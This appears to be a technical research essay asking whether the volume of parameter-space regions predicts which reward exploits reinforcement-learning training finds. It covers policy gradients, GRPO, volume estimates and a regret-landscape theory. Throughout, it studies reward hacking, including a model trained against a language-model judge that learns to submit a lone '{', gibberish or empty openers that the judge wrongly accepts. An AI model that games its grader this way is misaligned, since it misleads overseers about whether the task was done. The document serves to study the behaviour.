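# Why parameter-space volume may mispredict which reward exploits reinforcement learning finds

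## Policies, exploits and the two spaces in which training can be described

In reinforcement learning, a system produces some behaviour, a scoring rule gives that behaviour a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Scoring rules seldom capture everything their designers want. An exploit is behaviour that earns high reward without doing what the designers intended. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of machine-learning systems that surprised their makers. In many of them, the system did what the task literally specified but not what it was meant to achieve. The paper also gives the example of a household robot whose reward rises as visible clutter falls, which could lead it to hide things in the wrong cabinets.

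A scoring rule can have many exploits, and a training run may find one, several or none of them. Predicting which ones it will find would help people decide which flaw to repair first. One possible predictor is the volume that each exploit occupies in parameter space. This space has one dimension for each of a neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers its behaviour depends on, so every possible version of the network is a point in it. Some behaviours occupy larger regions than others, and a larger region seems easier for training to reach. Testing that guess on exploits requires a precise account of what training does and what it means for training to reach an exploit.

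### A judge that accepts a bracket

Suppose researchers train a language model to solve mathematics problems and use a second language model as the judge. The judge compares each answer with a reference solution and replies yes or no, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. Such a judge is useful because hand-written checking rules reject many correct answers in an unfamiliar form. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that rule-based checkers missed 14% of correct responses on average.

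They also found that the alternative, a fine-tuned judge model, can be exploited. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, using such a judge to re-check answers that the checking rules had rejected. At around 450 training iterations the reward surged, but an independent check by the stronger model GPT-4o showed no such gain and later a steep fall. The model had begun to submit a lone "{" or long stretches of gibberish, and the judge was marking these as correct. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar exploit, in which the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word, word fragment or symbol) and consisted only of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:".

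A language model writes one token at a time. It uses its weights and the text so far to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the software samples one token from them. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole answer. The weights, written θ, therefore determine a probability π(y | x; θ) for every possible output y to every prompt x, and this mapping from prompts to output probabilities is called the policy. A rollout is one sampled output together with its reward. Here the output is one attempted answer, though in other settings it can be a long episode of actions. In the running example, an answer consisting only of "{" has a tiny but nonzero probability under the policy before training.

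### How a reward changes the weights

Most methods for training language models in this way are policy-gradient methods. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces them to one line, which for a whole output reads:

Δθ = α · A · ∇ log π(y | x; θ)

The last factor is the direction in parameter space in which a small change to the weights raises the log-probability of the sampled output y fastest. The advantage A measures how much better the output scored than a reference level, called the baseline. A positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, and doubling the advantage doubles the step. The learning rate α keeps each step small.

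The formula comes from differentiating the expected reward, which is the sum over all outputs of π(y) · R(y), where R(y) is the reward. Its gradient is the sum of R(y) · ∇π(y). Since ∇π(y) equals π(y) · ∇ log π(y), the gradient is also the average of R(y) · ∇ log π(y) over outputs drawn from the policy. It can therefore be estimated from rollouts and their rewards, without any information about how the judge works. Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to one, but reduces the noise in the estimate. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved for a broad family of such rules that the average update never points against the gradient of expected reward.

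The weighting by π(y) affects which exploits training can reinforce. If a policy never writes "{" during a run, it gets no reward for it, even if the judge would have readily accepted it. The probability of "{" can still drift because all outputs share the same parameters, but the reward that "{" would have earned does not raise it.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is the variant behind the experiments described so far in which the bracket appeared. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a way to do without a separate network for estimating the baseline. For each prompt the policy produces a group of outputs, and each output's advantage is

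Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

where rᵢ is its reward. Every token in the output receives the same advantage.

A group of eight answers to a hard problem might contain seven honest attempts that fail and one answer, "{", that the judge accepts. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is the square root of 1/8 × 7/8, about 0.331. The bracket's advantage is 0.875 / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each honest failure gets about −0.38. As *OR Else* (2026) points out, these numbers depend on the convention for the standard deviation. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), which trained a small model against seven different judges, divides the sum of squared deviations by seven instead of eight, so the bracket gets +2.47.

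An honest correct answer in the bracket's place would have received exactly the same advantage, since only the reward enters the formula. What does change the advantage is the fate of the other seven answers:

| Accepted answers in a group of eight | Advantage of an accepted answer | Advantage of a rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
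| 8 | 0 | (none) |

In the top and bottom rows every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group's rewards do not change the weights. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Such groups are common. In one GRPO run that trained a model to assess image quality, *MR-IQA-2* (2026) counted 3,282 of them among 20,832 groups, or 15.75%. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training library, lists their share among the metrics the software logs. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) discards them and keeps sampling until every group in the batch contains both successes and failures.

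When an exploit is rare, it can take many samples to get at least one success and one failure. If each output has probability p of earning the reward, the expected number is 1/(p(1−p)) − 1, according to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025). That is about 10 when p is 0.1 and about 1,000 when p is 0.001. On a problem that the policy cannot solve honestly, p may be only the probability that it writes an exploit and the judge accepts it.

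Rewarding an exploit once does not transform the policy. Many implementations clip the objective, so that a single batch of rollouts gives no incentive to raise a probability beyond a fixed multiple of its old value. *DAPO* gives an example with the usual multiple of 1.2, where a token with probability 0.01 can rise to about 0.012 before the incentive stops. An exploit that starts out rare therefore has to be sampled and rewarded by the judge many times before it becomes common.

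### Two descriptions of one process

Training can be described in two ways, and Williams gives both. In one, training is a search through the space of all weight settings for the point where expected reward is highest. As long as the supply of problems and the judge's behaviour stay fixed, expected reward is a fixed function of the weights. An exploit is then a region of this space, made up of all the weight settings at which the policy regularly answers "{" and collects reward for it. A training run is a path that either enters the region or does not, and it is natural to ask how large the region is.

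The other description uses the policy's output probabilities instead of its weights. For each prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible output, and these probabilities sum to one. At the start of training, honest attempts have nearly all of the probability and "{" has very little. Training then shifts probability toward outputs with positive advantage and away from the rest. This description represents the exploit by its probability rather than by the volume of a region in parameter space.

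The two spaces coincide in the simplest learner that Williams treats. It has one adjustable number, p, and outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its position in parameter space, the interval from 0 to 1, is also its distribution over outputs. One of his rules changes p by ρ · r · (y − p) after each trial, where y is the output, r the reward and ρ a small constant. Let 1 stand for the bracket, which always earns a reward of 1, and 0 for an honest attempt, which always fails and earns 0. Then p changes only on trials where the learner outputs the bracket, by ρ(1−p) each time, so the average change per trial is ρp(1−p).

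The relationship between parameters and policy is more complicated in a language model, which has billions of weights. Many different weight settings produce the same policy. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves every output probability unchanged. A training step that makes "{" more likely on one problem also changes the probabilities on other problems. We therefore cannot infer the size of an exploit's region in parameter space from its current probability, or use that size to infer how often the starting policy will try the exploit.

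The two descriptions are linked at every step through the training data. *DeepSeekMath* writes the gradient of many training methods in one common form, with the source of the data as a separate component. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the source is a fixed collection of examples. In GRPO, it is the current policy, which makes GRPO an on-policy method. The next move in parameter space under GRPO therefore depends on which outputs the current policy happens to produce.

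### When an exploit counts as reached

Rollouts are random, so two runs from the same starting weights can end differently, and "training finds this exploit" can at best describe how often this happens. An exploit's reachability is the share of training runs, under a stated set-up and budget, in which the policy comes to use it regularly. The set-up includes the starting policy, prompts, judge, algorithm and sampling settings.

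Whether a run is recorded as finding an exploit can depend on the training budget alone. The run in which Huang and colleagues saw the bracket showed no gap between the judge's scores and GPT-4o's until about iteration 450, so an observer who stopped at 300 would have recorded no exploit. The set-up matters just as much. Lyu and colleagues gave each run 300 steps of 32 prompts with eight answers each, or 76,800 rollouts in all. With one judge, all three runs led to regular use of an exploit when earlier fine-tuning had included examples of exploits, and none of the three did when it had not. Three runs give only a coarse estimate, because an exploit with a true reachability of 40% would still appear in all three about 6% of the time.

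The word "regularly" is needed because "finding" an exploit can also mean that it merely appears among the rollouts. Lyu and colleagues ran a policy without the special fine-tuning against the same judge that was exploited with the bracket in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Only five of this policy's 76,800 answers were exploits of any known type, and it did not come to use them regularly.

Deciding whether a policy uses an exploit regularly requires a threshold. Lyu and colleagues tested the policy every ten steps on 100 problems, with two answers to each, and measured the share of answers that used a given exploit and were wrong but accepted by the judge. They recorded the exploit as established once that share was at least five percentage points above its starting value in two consecutive tests.

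Reachability, as defined here, concerns whether an exploit comes into regular use at some point within the budget, not whether it dominates at the end of training. The run that Zhao and colleagues describe did collapse into empty openers, but in three of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a different exploit had replaced the first one by the final step. A predictor could therefore do well on which exploit takes hold first and still do badly on which one dominates at the end.

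A policy may never reach an exploit, even one that the judge would reward. When Huang and colleagues fed wrong answers made of empty symbols such as "{" to their fine-tuned judge, it accepted 29.5% of them. The model from which they had built that judge accepted 23.6%, yet the policy they trained against this original model never took up the exploit. They suspected that the policy was too weak to use the flaw. One could instead look for a geometric explanation by comparing the sizes of the regions of parameter space in which a policy exploits each judge, and expect more runs to reach the larger region. That expectation holds only if the volume of an exploit's region in parameter space predicts the share of on-policy training runs that reach it.

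## What parameter-space volume measures and how well it predicts supervised training

Most of what researchers know about volume comes from supervised learning, in which a network learns to reproduce the correct answers in a fixed set of examples. Training lowers the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. A large network can usually fit the same examples in many ways, but only some of these solutions generalize, meaning that they also give correct answers on new examples. Training tends to find solutions that generalize, and one explanation is that they occupy more of parameter space than those that don't. If volume determines which solutions supervised training finds, it might also determine which reward exploits reinforcement learning finds. But the literature uses "basin size" for at least three different quantities, and evidence about one may not apply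 to another.

### Three quantities called basin size

Parameter-space volume can mean the size of the region around a particular setting of the weights where the loss stays low or the network's behaviour stays nearly the same. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) call this the local volume in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*.

Another quantity is the size of the basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which a given training rule ends at a given solution. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) estimated this size by training between 10,000 and a million networks from random starting weights and counting how often each solution appeared.

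The remaining quantity is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute a given function without any training. A function here is a complete assignment of outputs to inputs. The probability sums over every part of parameter space in which the function occurs. For example, reordering ten different hidden units gives 10! = 3,628,800 weight settings with identical behaviour. The function's probability includes all of these copies, while the neighbourhood around one setting usually contains only one.

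A network with a single weight θ between 0 and 10 shows how far these quantities can differ. Suppose its loss is zero in two flat valleys, A from 0 to 3 and B from 9.9 to 10. Between them, the loss climbs steeply to a ridge at 3.1, then slopes gently down to B. Valley A is 30 times as wide as B, so it has 30 times the local volume and a randomly drawn weight is 30 times as likely to land in it. But gradient descent, which moves the weight downhill in small steps, ends in A only if it starts to the left of the ridge. With uniformly random starting weights, 31% of runs end in A and 69% in B. If every run started at θ = 5, all of them would end in B.

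An exploit's reachability is most like the size of a basin of attraction, since both are measured by counting training runs. Most of the measurements and theorems are about local volume or the probability of a random draw, which help predict exploits only if they track what training does.

### Estimating a local volume

Scherlis and Belrose start from the weights of a trained network, which they call the anchor. To compare other networks with it, they mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two networks assign the same probabilities to every output and grows as the probabilities differ more. The neighbourhood consists of all the points that a straight line from the anchor can reach before the average divergence hits a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This shape, called a star domain, can have long, thin arms.

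To measure this shape, the algorithm picks a random direction u and searches along it for the distance r(u) at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. It repeats this for many directions and computes

volume ≈ (Aₙ / n) · average of r(u)ⁿ

where n is the number of weights and Aₙ is the surface area of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. In two dimensions A₂ is 2π, so for a circle of radius r the formula gives the familiar πr². The exponent n appears because doubling a shape's length in every direction multiplies its volume by 2ⁿ.

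The exponent also makes the estimate unreliable. With a million weights, a direction that is 1% longer than another contributes more than 10⁴³⁰⁰ times as much to the average. The average therefore depends almost entirely on the longest directions, which random sampling hardly ever finds.

An ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions that extends 1 from its centre along 500 axes and 100 along the other 500 has the same volume as a ball of radius 10. But a random direction points partly along every axis, so the short axes limit the distance to the boundary, which is almost always about 1.4. The estimate is therefore usually about 1.4¹⁰⁰⁰ times the volume of the unit ball instead of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times, which is too small by about 850 orders of magnitude. The estimator is unbiased only because extremely rare samples would be large enough to make up the difference. The probability of overestimating by m orders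 of magnitude is at most one in 10ᵐ, so Scherlis and Belrose treat the result as a lower bound.

Preconditioning raises this bound by sampling long directions more often and then correcting for having done so. A matrix P turns each random direction u into a vector v = Pu. The algorithm measures the radius r along v and divides rⁿ by |v|ⁿ. For the ellipsoid, the ideal matrix stretches the long axes by 10 and shrinks the short ones by 10, and every sample then gives the exact volume. In a real network the long axes are unknown, but Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps a running average of the squared gradient for every weight, and a low average suggests that the loss is flat in that direction. Preconditioning with these averages raised the estimates by more than extra sampling plausibly could have. It is unclear how far the estimates still fall short of the true volume.

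Some neighbourhoods have infinite volume. In one set of handwritten digits, for example, several pixels are always blank, so the weights attached to them can grow without limit and not affect the network's output on those digits. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each point by its probability under the Gaussian distribution used to initialize the network. The local volume is then the probability that a random initialization lands in the neighbourhood. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate this probability at about 1 in 10^360,000,000, which averages to a factor of roughly 10^12 per weight.

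They also compared two versions of ConvNeXt, an image classifier, each with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by rewarding poor performance on a separate set of images, so that it fitted its training data but generalized badly. The poisoned network ended up with the smaller local volume, although it had the larger one for much of training, until around step 30,000. This fits the idea that training avoids badly generalizing solutions because they occupy little volume, but the two networks were minimizing different losses, so the comparison doesn't test that idea directly.

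A related quantity, the local learning coefficient, describes how quickly a neighbourhood shrinks as the conditions for belonging to it tighten. Let V(c) be the volume of the region around a solution in which the loss is at most c above its minimum. As c approaches zero,

V(c) ~ c^λ

and the exponent λ is the coefficient. In an ordinary bowl the loss grows with the square of the distance, so the radius is proportional to √c, and with N weights λ is N/2. Suppose there are two weights. If the loss depends on both, λ is 1, and making c 100 times smaller makes the volume 100 times smaller. If the loss depends on only one of them, λ is ½ and the volume becomes only 10 times smaller. A higher coefficient thus means a narrower solution once c is small enough. Still, two solutions with the same λ can have very different volumes, because λ ignores any constant factor in front of c^λ.

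### From volume to a prediction about training

The volume hypothesis is the idea that, among low-loss solutions, training finds each about in proportion to its volume. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, proposed it under that name. In its strong form, a trained network is a random draw from the distribution

p(θ) ∝ ρ(θ) · exp(−L(θ))

where ρ is the probability density of the starting weights and L is the loss. If two points have the same loss and the same starting density, training is then equally likely to end at either, so one kind of solution can be more common than another only by taking up more space.

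Scherlis and Belrose think this version is probably false for real networks. A training method that adds carefully chosen noise to every step would approach the distribution, but only after an unrealistically long time. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Its noise is stronger in steep directions than in flat ones, so the weights do not spread out within a valley as the formula requires.

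They find a weaker version more realistic. It leaves open where in a low-loss region the weights end up, and requires only that the total probability of ending in a region be proportional to the region's volume under the starting distribution. Whether this holds for two low-loss regions A and B depends on two terms:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [V(A) / V(B)] + log [d(A) / d(B)]

Here P is the probability that training ends in a region, V is the region's volume, and d is the factor by which training has raised the average probability density there. Before training, d is 1 everywhere, so P depends only on V. Scherlis and Belrose suggest, as a testable hypothesis, that the volume term is still the larger one at the end of training. This is not true in the example with one weight, where V(A)/V(B) is 30 but training raises the density by a factor of only 1.03 in A and 69 in B, because the long slope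 leads so many starting points into B.

There is a mathematical reason to expect volume to favour solutions that generalize. Suppose a small network can express the true rule behind the data, and a larger network contains that small network as a part. If the connections from the other units into that part stay close to zero, the other units' remaining weights can take almost any values. The simple solution should therefore fill a larger region than a solution that needs every unit.

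*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) uses this reasoning to prove a theorem about ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. Suppose weights are drawn uniformly from all the settings within fixed bounds that fit n examples. If a network of width w and depth d can express the true rule, then a randomly drawn network of width W and depth D will, with high probability, have an error rate on new inputs of at most about wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound grows in proportion to W, while the number of weights grows with W squared, so making the network too wide raises the bound relatively little. A similar bound holds even if an adversary has corrupted some of the labels. But the theorem concerns random draws, which are not a feasible way to train a network, so experiments are needed to test whether SGD behaves like them.

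### Random guessing against gradient descent

Chiang and colleagues ran such an experiment with a method they called guess-and-check, which draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and repeats this until the network classifies all the training examples correctly. Only volume can therefore favour one solution over another. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of image, using 2 to 32 training examples and a network of more than 10,000 weights. The guessed networks were about as accurate on new images as those trained with SGD, but only when the networks compared had similar normalized losses. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged in their slides that SGD would have done much better without that matching.

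Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the agreement between SGD and guess-and-check depended on an unusual choice of starting weights. Weights drawn between −1 and 1 produce such large outputs that the loss, and with it the gradient, becomes tiny as soon as the network fits its examples, so SGD practically stops. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD reached an average accuracy of 83.6% from these weights and guess-and-check reached 82.8%. When Peleg and Hein used a standard initialization, SGD rose to 96.3% and guess-and-check did not improve. They also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted every example, and it almost always moved to a better solution. So the kind of network that SGD finds takes up only a small part of the volume of networks that fit those 16 images.

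Mingard and colleagues had found a result more favourable to volume by directly comparing the basin of attraction with the probability of a random draw. They trained a network on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, then recorded how it labelled 100 new images. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label those images, yet the same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability in both a million SGD runs and a million simulated random draws. For these common labellings, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten.

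That is very close on a scale of 10³⁰, but a factor of ten could easily reverse the order of the few most likely outcomes, which a prediction about exploits would often have to rank. The random draws were also simulated with a Gaussian process, an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Peleg and Hein argue that it therefore does not apply to practical networks.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, investigated whether the amount of data could explain such conflicting results. They cited Peleg and Hein's experiments and work by Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger datasets and often found that typical low-loss networks generalized at least as well as those trained with SGD. Guess-and-check cannot settle whether the amount of data is responsible, because hardly any random network fits more than a few dozen examples.

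Pakman and colleagues instead used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics for counting states that are too rare to find by chance. Their networks had about 76,000 or 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, so volume was a count of weight settings. The algorithm keeps an estimate, g, of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. At each step it proposes flipping a few weights and accepts the change with probability min(1, g_old / g_new), which steers it toward combinations that seem rare. It then raises the estimate for its current combination, making another visit less likely. Once it has visited all the combinations about equally often, it repeats the process with smaller adjustments. The slowest run took 645 hours.

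The final counts gave the most probable test accuracy of a random network that fits all the training examples. The table shows how many percentage points higher the test accuracy was with gradient descent, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

| Dataset and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
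| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

The gap narrows in every row between 30 and 300 examples, and in all but one between 300 and 600. These figures are for gradient descent on the whole dataset at once. With SGD, three of the six gaps widen again after 300 examples, by about one point at most.

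Part of the narrowing may come from both methods approaching 100% accuracy. On MNIST, the random base network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by this measure gradient descent's advantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The results support the view that the optimizer matters less as data grows, but they do not show that only volume matters. Networks with only two possible values per weight may also behave differently from ordinary ones.

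The shape of the network also matters, but nobody has reduced its effects to a simple rule. Peleg and Hein found that extra width left guess-and-check mostly unaffected and extra depth made it worse. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, extra width usually helped random networks and extra depth had mixed effects. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorization, a simplified model, random sampling generalizes worse with width and better with depth.

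### More data changes which solution is largest

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on training sets ranging from 60 MNIST images to all 60,000. They then measured the local volume around each network using only its loss on the original 60 images, which all the networks fitted. The network trained on only those 60 had the largest volume but was by far the least accurate on new images, at 67.5%, compared with 97.7% for the network trained on the full dataset.

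Volume therefore predicted which solution training would find, but not which one would generalize best. Only the first matters for predicting exploits, so this result is more encouraging for that use of volume than for the theory that large volumes explain generalization.

As Fan and colleagues added examples, nearly all the neighbourhoods shrank. The neighbourhoods around networks trained on less data soon vanished because these networks did not fit the new examples, and a solution whose neighbourhood had been relatively small then had the largest one. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the solution that training found had the largest neighbourhood of those they compared at every dataset size.

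Two other tasks, classifying points on a spiral and arithmetic modulo 97, did not follow this pattern. At larger dataset sizes, training sometimes found solutions with less volume than others that also fitted the data. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many such small solutions, with a large total volume. This is a reasonable reply because the volume hypothesis concerns totals. But it also means that measuring the neighbourhood around one network cannot refute the hypothesis, and that measuring it around one example of an exploit could badly underestimate the exploit's total volume.

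In the arithmetic task, volume also shrank substantially between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, while accuracy on new problems rose sharply and the training loss hardly changed. So even on a fixed dataset, training can move from a larger-volume solution to a smaller one after it has fitted the examples.

### Rescaling a network without changing what it does

A further objection to local volume, regardless of the amount of data, is that rescaling a network's weights can change the volume without changing the function the network computes. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling all the weights that lead into a hidden layer doubles the layer's outputs, and halving all the weights that lead out of it cancels the effect. The network computes the same function from a different point in parameter space. Suppose that 100 weights lead into the layer and 10 lead out. The rescaling doubles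 the neighbourhood's width along 100 axes and halves it along 10, so its ordinary volume grows by a factor of 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷. Other scaling factors can make the volume arbitrarily large or small.

Fan and colleagues found that rescaling doesn't change the star-shaped volume of a two-weight model with output w₂w₁x. Rescaling stretches one weight and compresses the other by the same factor, so the effects on volume cancel. They don't cancel when the numbers of stretched and compressed weights differ. In most of their experiments, Fan and colleagues corrected for this problem by scaling the random steps in each layer to the size of its weights.

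The more common reply to the rescaling problem is to measure volume under the distribution from which the initial weights are drawn, as Scherlis and Belrose do. Two rescaled copies of a network can still have different volumes, but the difference now reflects how likely each copy is to be drawn. The probability that random weights compute a given function does not have this problem, because it already includes every rescaled copy.

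This reply makes volume well defined but not a good predictor. Changing the scale of the starting weights does not affect the probability that a randomly drawn ReLU network classifies images in a particular way, so guess-and-check performs the same at every scale. But in Peleg and Hein's experiment, switching from one initialization to another raised SGD's accuracy from 83.6% to 96.3%, an improvement that volume in this sense cannot explain. The choice of measure is also less obvious when training starts from an existing model instead of random weights, because the relevant quantity may then be the density of solutions around that model.

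These studies all keep the dataset fixed during a training run. Madhow and Wang sample from the networks that fit one set of examples, and Mingard and colleagues compare SGD with random draws on the same 10,000 images. With the data fixed, the loss at each point in parameter space and the volume of each solution stay the same throughout training. This condition matters because Fan and colleagues found that adding examples changed which solution was largest. They chose which examples to add, whereas in on-policy reinforcement learning the examples come from the policy and change as it does.

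## The case that geometry governs reinforcement learning too

In on-policy training the examples change with the policy, but if the prompts and the judge are fixed, expected reward is still a fixed function of the weights. A region of high reward therefore has a definite volume, just like a region of low supervised loss. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory on this. The theory is the strongest form of the geometric view because it uses volume to predict which policies should come early in training and which late.

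### Regret and the Gibbs posterior

The theory replaces loss with regret, the expected reward that a policy loses by not being the best one available:

G(θ) = R_max − R(θ)

Here R(θ) is the expected reward of the policy with weights θ, and R_max is the highest expected reward that any weights can give. Suppose R_max is 1. An honest policy whose answers the judge accepts 70% of the time then has a regret of 0.3, while a policy that always answers "{" has a regret of 0 if the judge always accepts it. Regret measures only how far a policy falls short of satisfying the judge, even if the judge accepts answers the designers didn't want.

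Elliott and colleagues then study an idealized learner instead of gradient training. This learner keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it as rollouts arrive. After n rollouts, the distribution is

p(θ) ∝ φ(θ) · exp(−n · Gₙ(θ))

where φ is the distribution it started with and Gₙ is an estimate of regret from the n rollouts. This is called a Gibbs posterior. The rollouts may come from many different policies, so the estimate weights each one by how likely θ is to produce it, relative to the policy that actually did. In this way the posterior assigns a probability to every policy, even one whose typical outputs never appeared among the rollouts.

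The expression resembles the strong volume hypothesis, with n times the regret in place of the loss. The factor n controls how much reward matters compared with volume. If two settings of the weights have the same φ but one has an estimated regret 0.1 lower, that one is 2.7 times as probable as the other after 10 rollouts and about 22,000 times as probable after 100.

### The free energy formula and the critical sample size

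Adding up φ(θ) · exp(−n · Gₙ(θ)) over a region of parameter space gives the region's weight in the posterior. The negative logarithm of this sum is the region's free energy, F, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. For a region around a local minimum of regret, Elliott and colleagues prove that under certain conditions

F ≈ nG + λ log n

The first term is the number of rollouts times the regret at the minimum, which penalizes policies that earn too little. The second term penalizes narrowness, because λ is the local learning coefficient, the exponent that describes how fast a region's volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Elliott and colleagues treat λ as a measure of the policy's complexity.

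The logarithm comes from that shrinking volume. After n rollouts, only weights with regret within about 1/n of the minimum keep much of their probability. They fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ, whose negative logarithm is λ log n. The approximation leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of the starting distribution φ.

Now compare a simple policy with a more complex one that earns more. Let δG be the amount by which the complex policy's regret is lower and δλ the amount by which its coefficient is higher. It saves nδG in the first term and pays δλ log n in the second. The saving grows faster than the cost, and the two are equal at a critical sample size n*:

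n* / log n* = δλ / δG

In Elliott and colleagues' test of the theory, the average coefficient was 28.4 in the first phase of training and 126.2 in the second. If the second, more complex policy's regret were 0.05 lower than the first's, the right-hand side would be 97.8 / 0.05, or 1,956, and the critical size n* would be about 19,300 rollouts. At 10,000 rollouts, lower regret adds 500 to the complex policy's log odds and its higher coefficient subtracts about 900, so the simple policy is favoured by a factor of about e⁴⁰⁰. The switch is sudden because, near the critical size, every 100 additional rollouts multiply the odds in favour of the complex policy by about 90.

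### What the formula implies for exploits

An exploit can be broader or narrower than the honest policy it competes with, and can earn more or less reward. The formula gives a different order of events for each combination:

| Exploit compared with the honest policy | Expected order |
|---|---|
| Higher reward, broader | The exploit leads from the start |
| Higher reward, narrower | The honest policy leads until n*, then the exploit |
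| Lower reward, broader | The exploit leads until n*, then the honest policy |
| Lower reward, narrower | The exploit never leads |

Suppose the judge accepts 70% of an honest policy's answers and the policy has a coefficient of 30. A narrow exploit with a coefficient of 130 and an acceptance rate of 90% should displace it after about 4,200 rollouts. If the exploit's coefficient were 20 instead, it would lead from the beginning. A broad exploit with a coefficient of 20 could lead at first even if the judge accepted it only half the time, but honest answers would overtake it after about 280 rollouts.

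When two exploits earn the same reward, their relative odds under the formula depend only on their volumes. If their coefficients differ by 5, the broader exploit is more likely by a factor of about n⁵ after n rollouts, which is 10²⁰ for 10,000 rollouts. Almost every run should therefore find the broader exploit first.

This picture fits some of what happens in practice. The bracket exploit took over late in Huang and colleagues' run, as one would expect of a narrow exploit with a high reward. But the delay could equally have occurred because the policy rarely wrote "{".

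When Elliott and colleagues discuss reward hacking, they mostly apply the theory to the reward model, the network that learns to score answers from human preferences. This model may learn a simple pattern such as "longer responses are better" because that pattern takes up more volume than an accurate notion of quality. They also warn that training may settle on a simple policy that falls short of a safe, optimal one. More data would help in that case, but not against a narrow exploit that earns the highest reward, because the formula increasingly favours such an exploit as training goes on.

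### Stages of learning in a gridworld

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory in a task called cheese in the corner. A mouse moves up, down, left or right on an 11-by-11 grid until it reaches a piece of cheese or runs out of time. Reaching the cheese after T moves earns a reward of γ^(T−1), which is about 0.83 for ten moves with γ = 0.98. In a fraction α of episodes the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere, and in the rest it is in the top-left corner. There are only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so they could calculate regret exactly.

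The policy was a convolutional network with 15 convolutional layers. It learned by REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method from Williams's paper, without a baseline and with 9,600 episodes per update. Regret did not fall steadily. The network stayed with one strategy for a long time and then switched to a better one quite quickly. Elliott and colleagues trained 25 networks from different random seeds with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, a setting they chose because it most often produced two such switches. They estimated the coefficient six times in each phase:

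| Phase | Behaviour | Mean coefficient (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 (5.7) |
| 2b | Takes a shortest route to the corner, passing through the cheese if it can | 126.2 (47.0) |
| 3 | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 328.7 (85.2) |

The coefficient rose sharply at each switch while regret dropped, as the theory predicts. It did not simply duplicate regret or the overall size of the weights, since it was not a linear function of regret and the weights grew steadily without jumps. The switch from phase 2b to phase 3 was often visible even when Elliott and colleagues estimated the coefficient using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where both policies are optimal, though these estimates were much noisier.

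The estimates of λ are less exact than its definition suggests. Elliott and colleagues sampled weights near the trained network using noisy gradient steps, then multiplied the average rise in regret by 1,000. A coefficient of 28.4 means a rise of 0.028, and 328.7 means a rise of 0.33, which is more than a third of what an optimal policy earns in this task. A rise that large is far from the limit of vanishing tolerance in which λ is defined. A poor policy also has less reward to lose, which could lower its estimate. Elliott and colleagues chose their settings to keep the sampled policies from becoming as bad as a generic policy, but poor policies still have less reward to lose than good ones.

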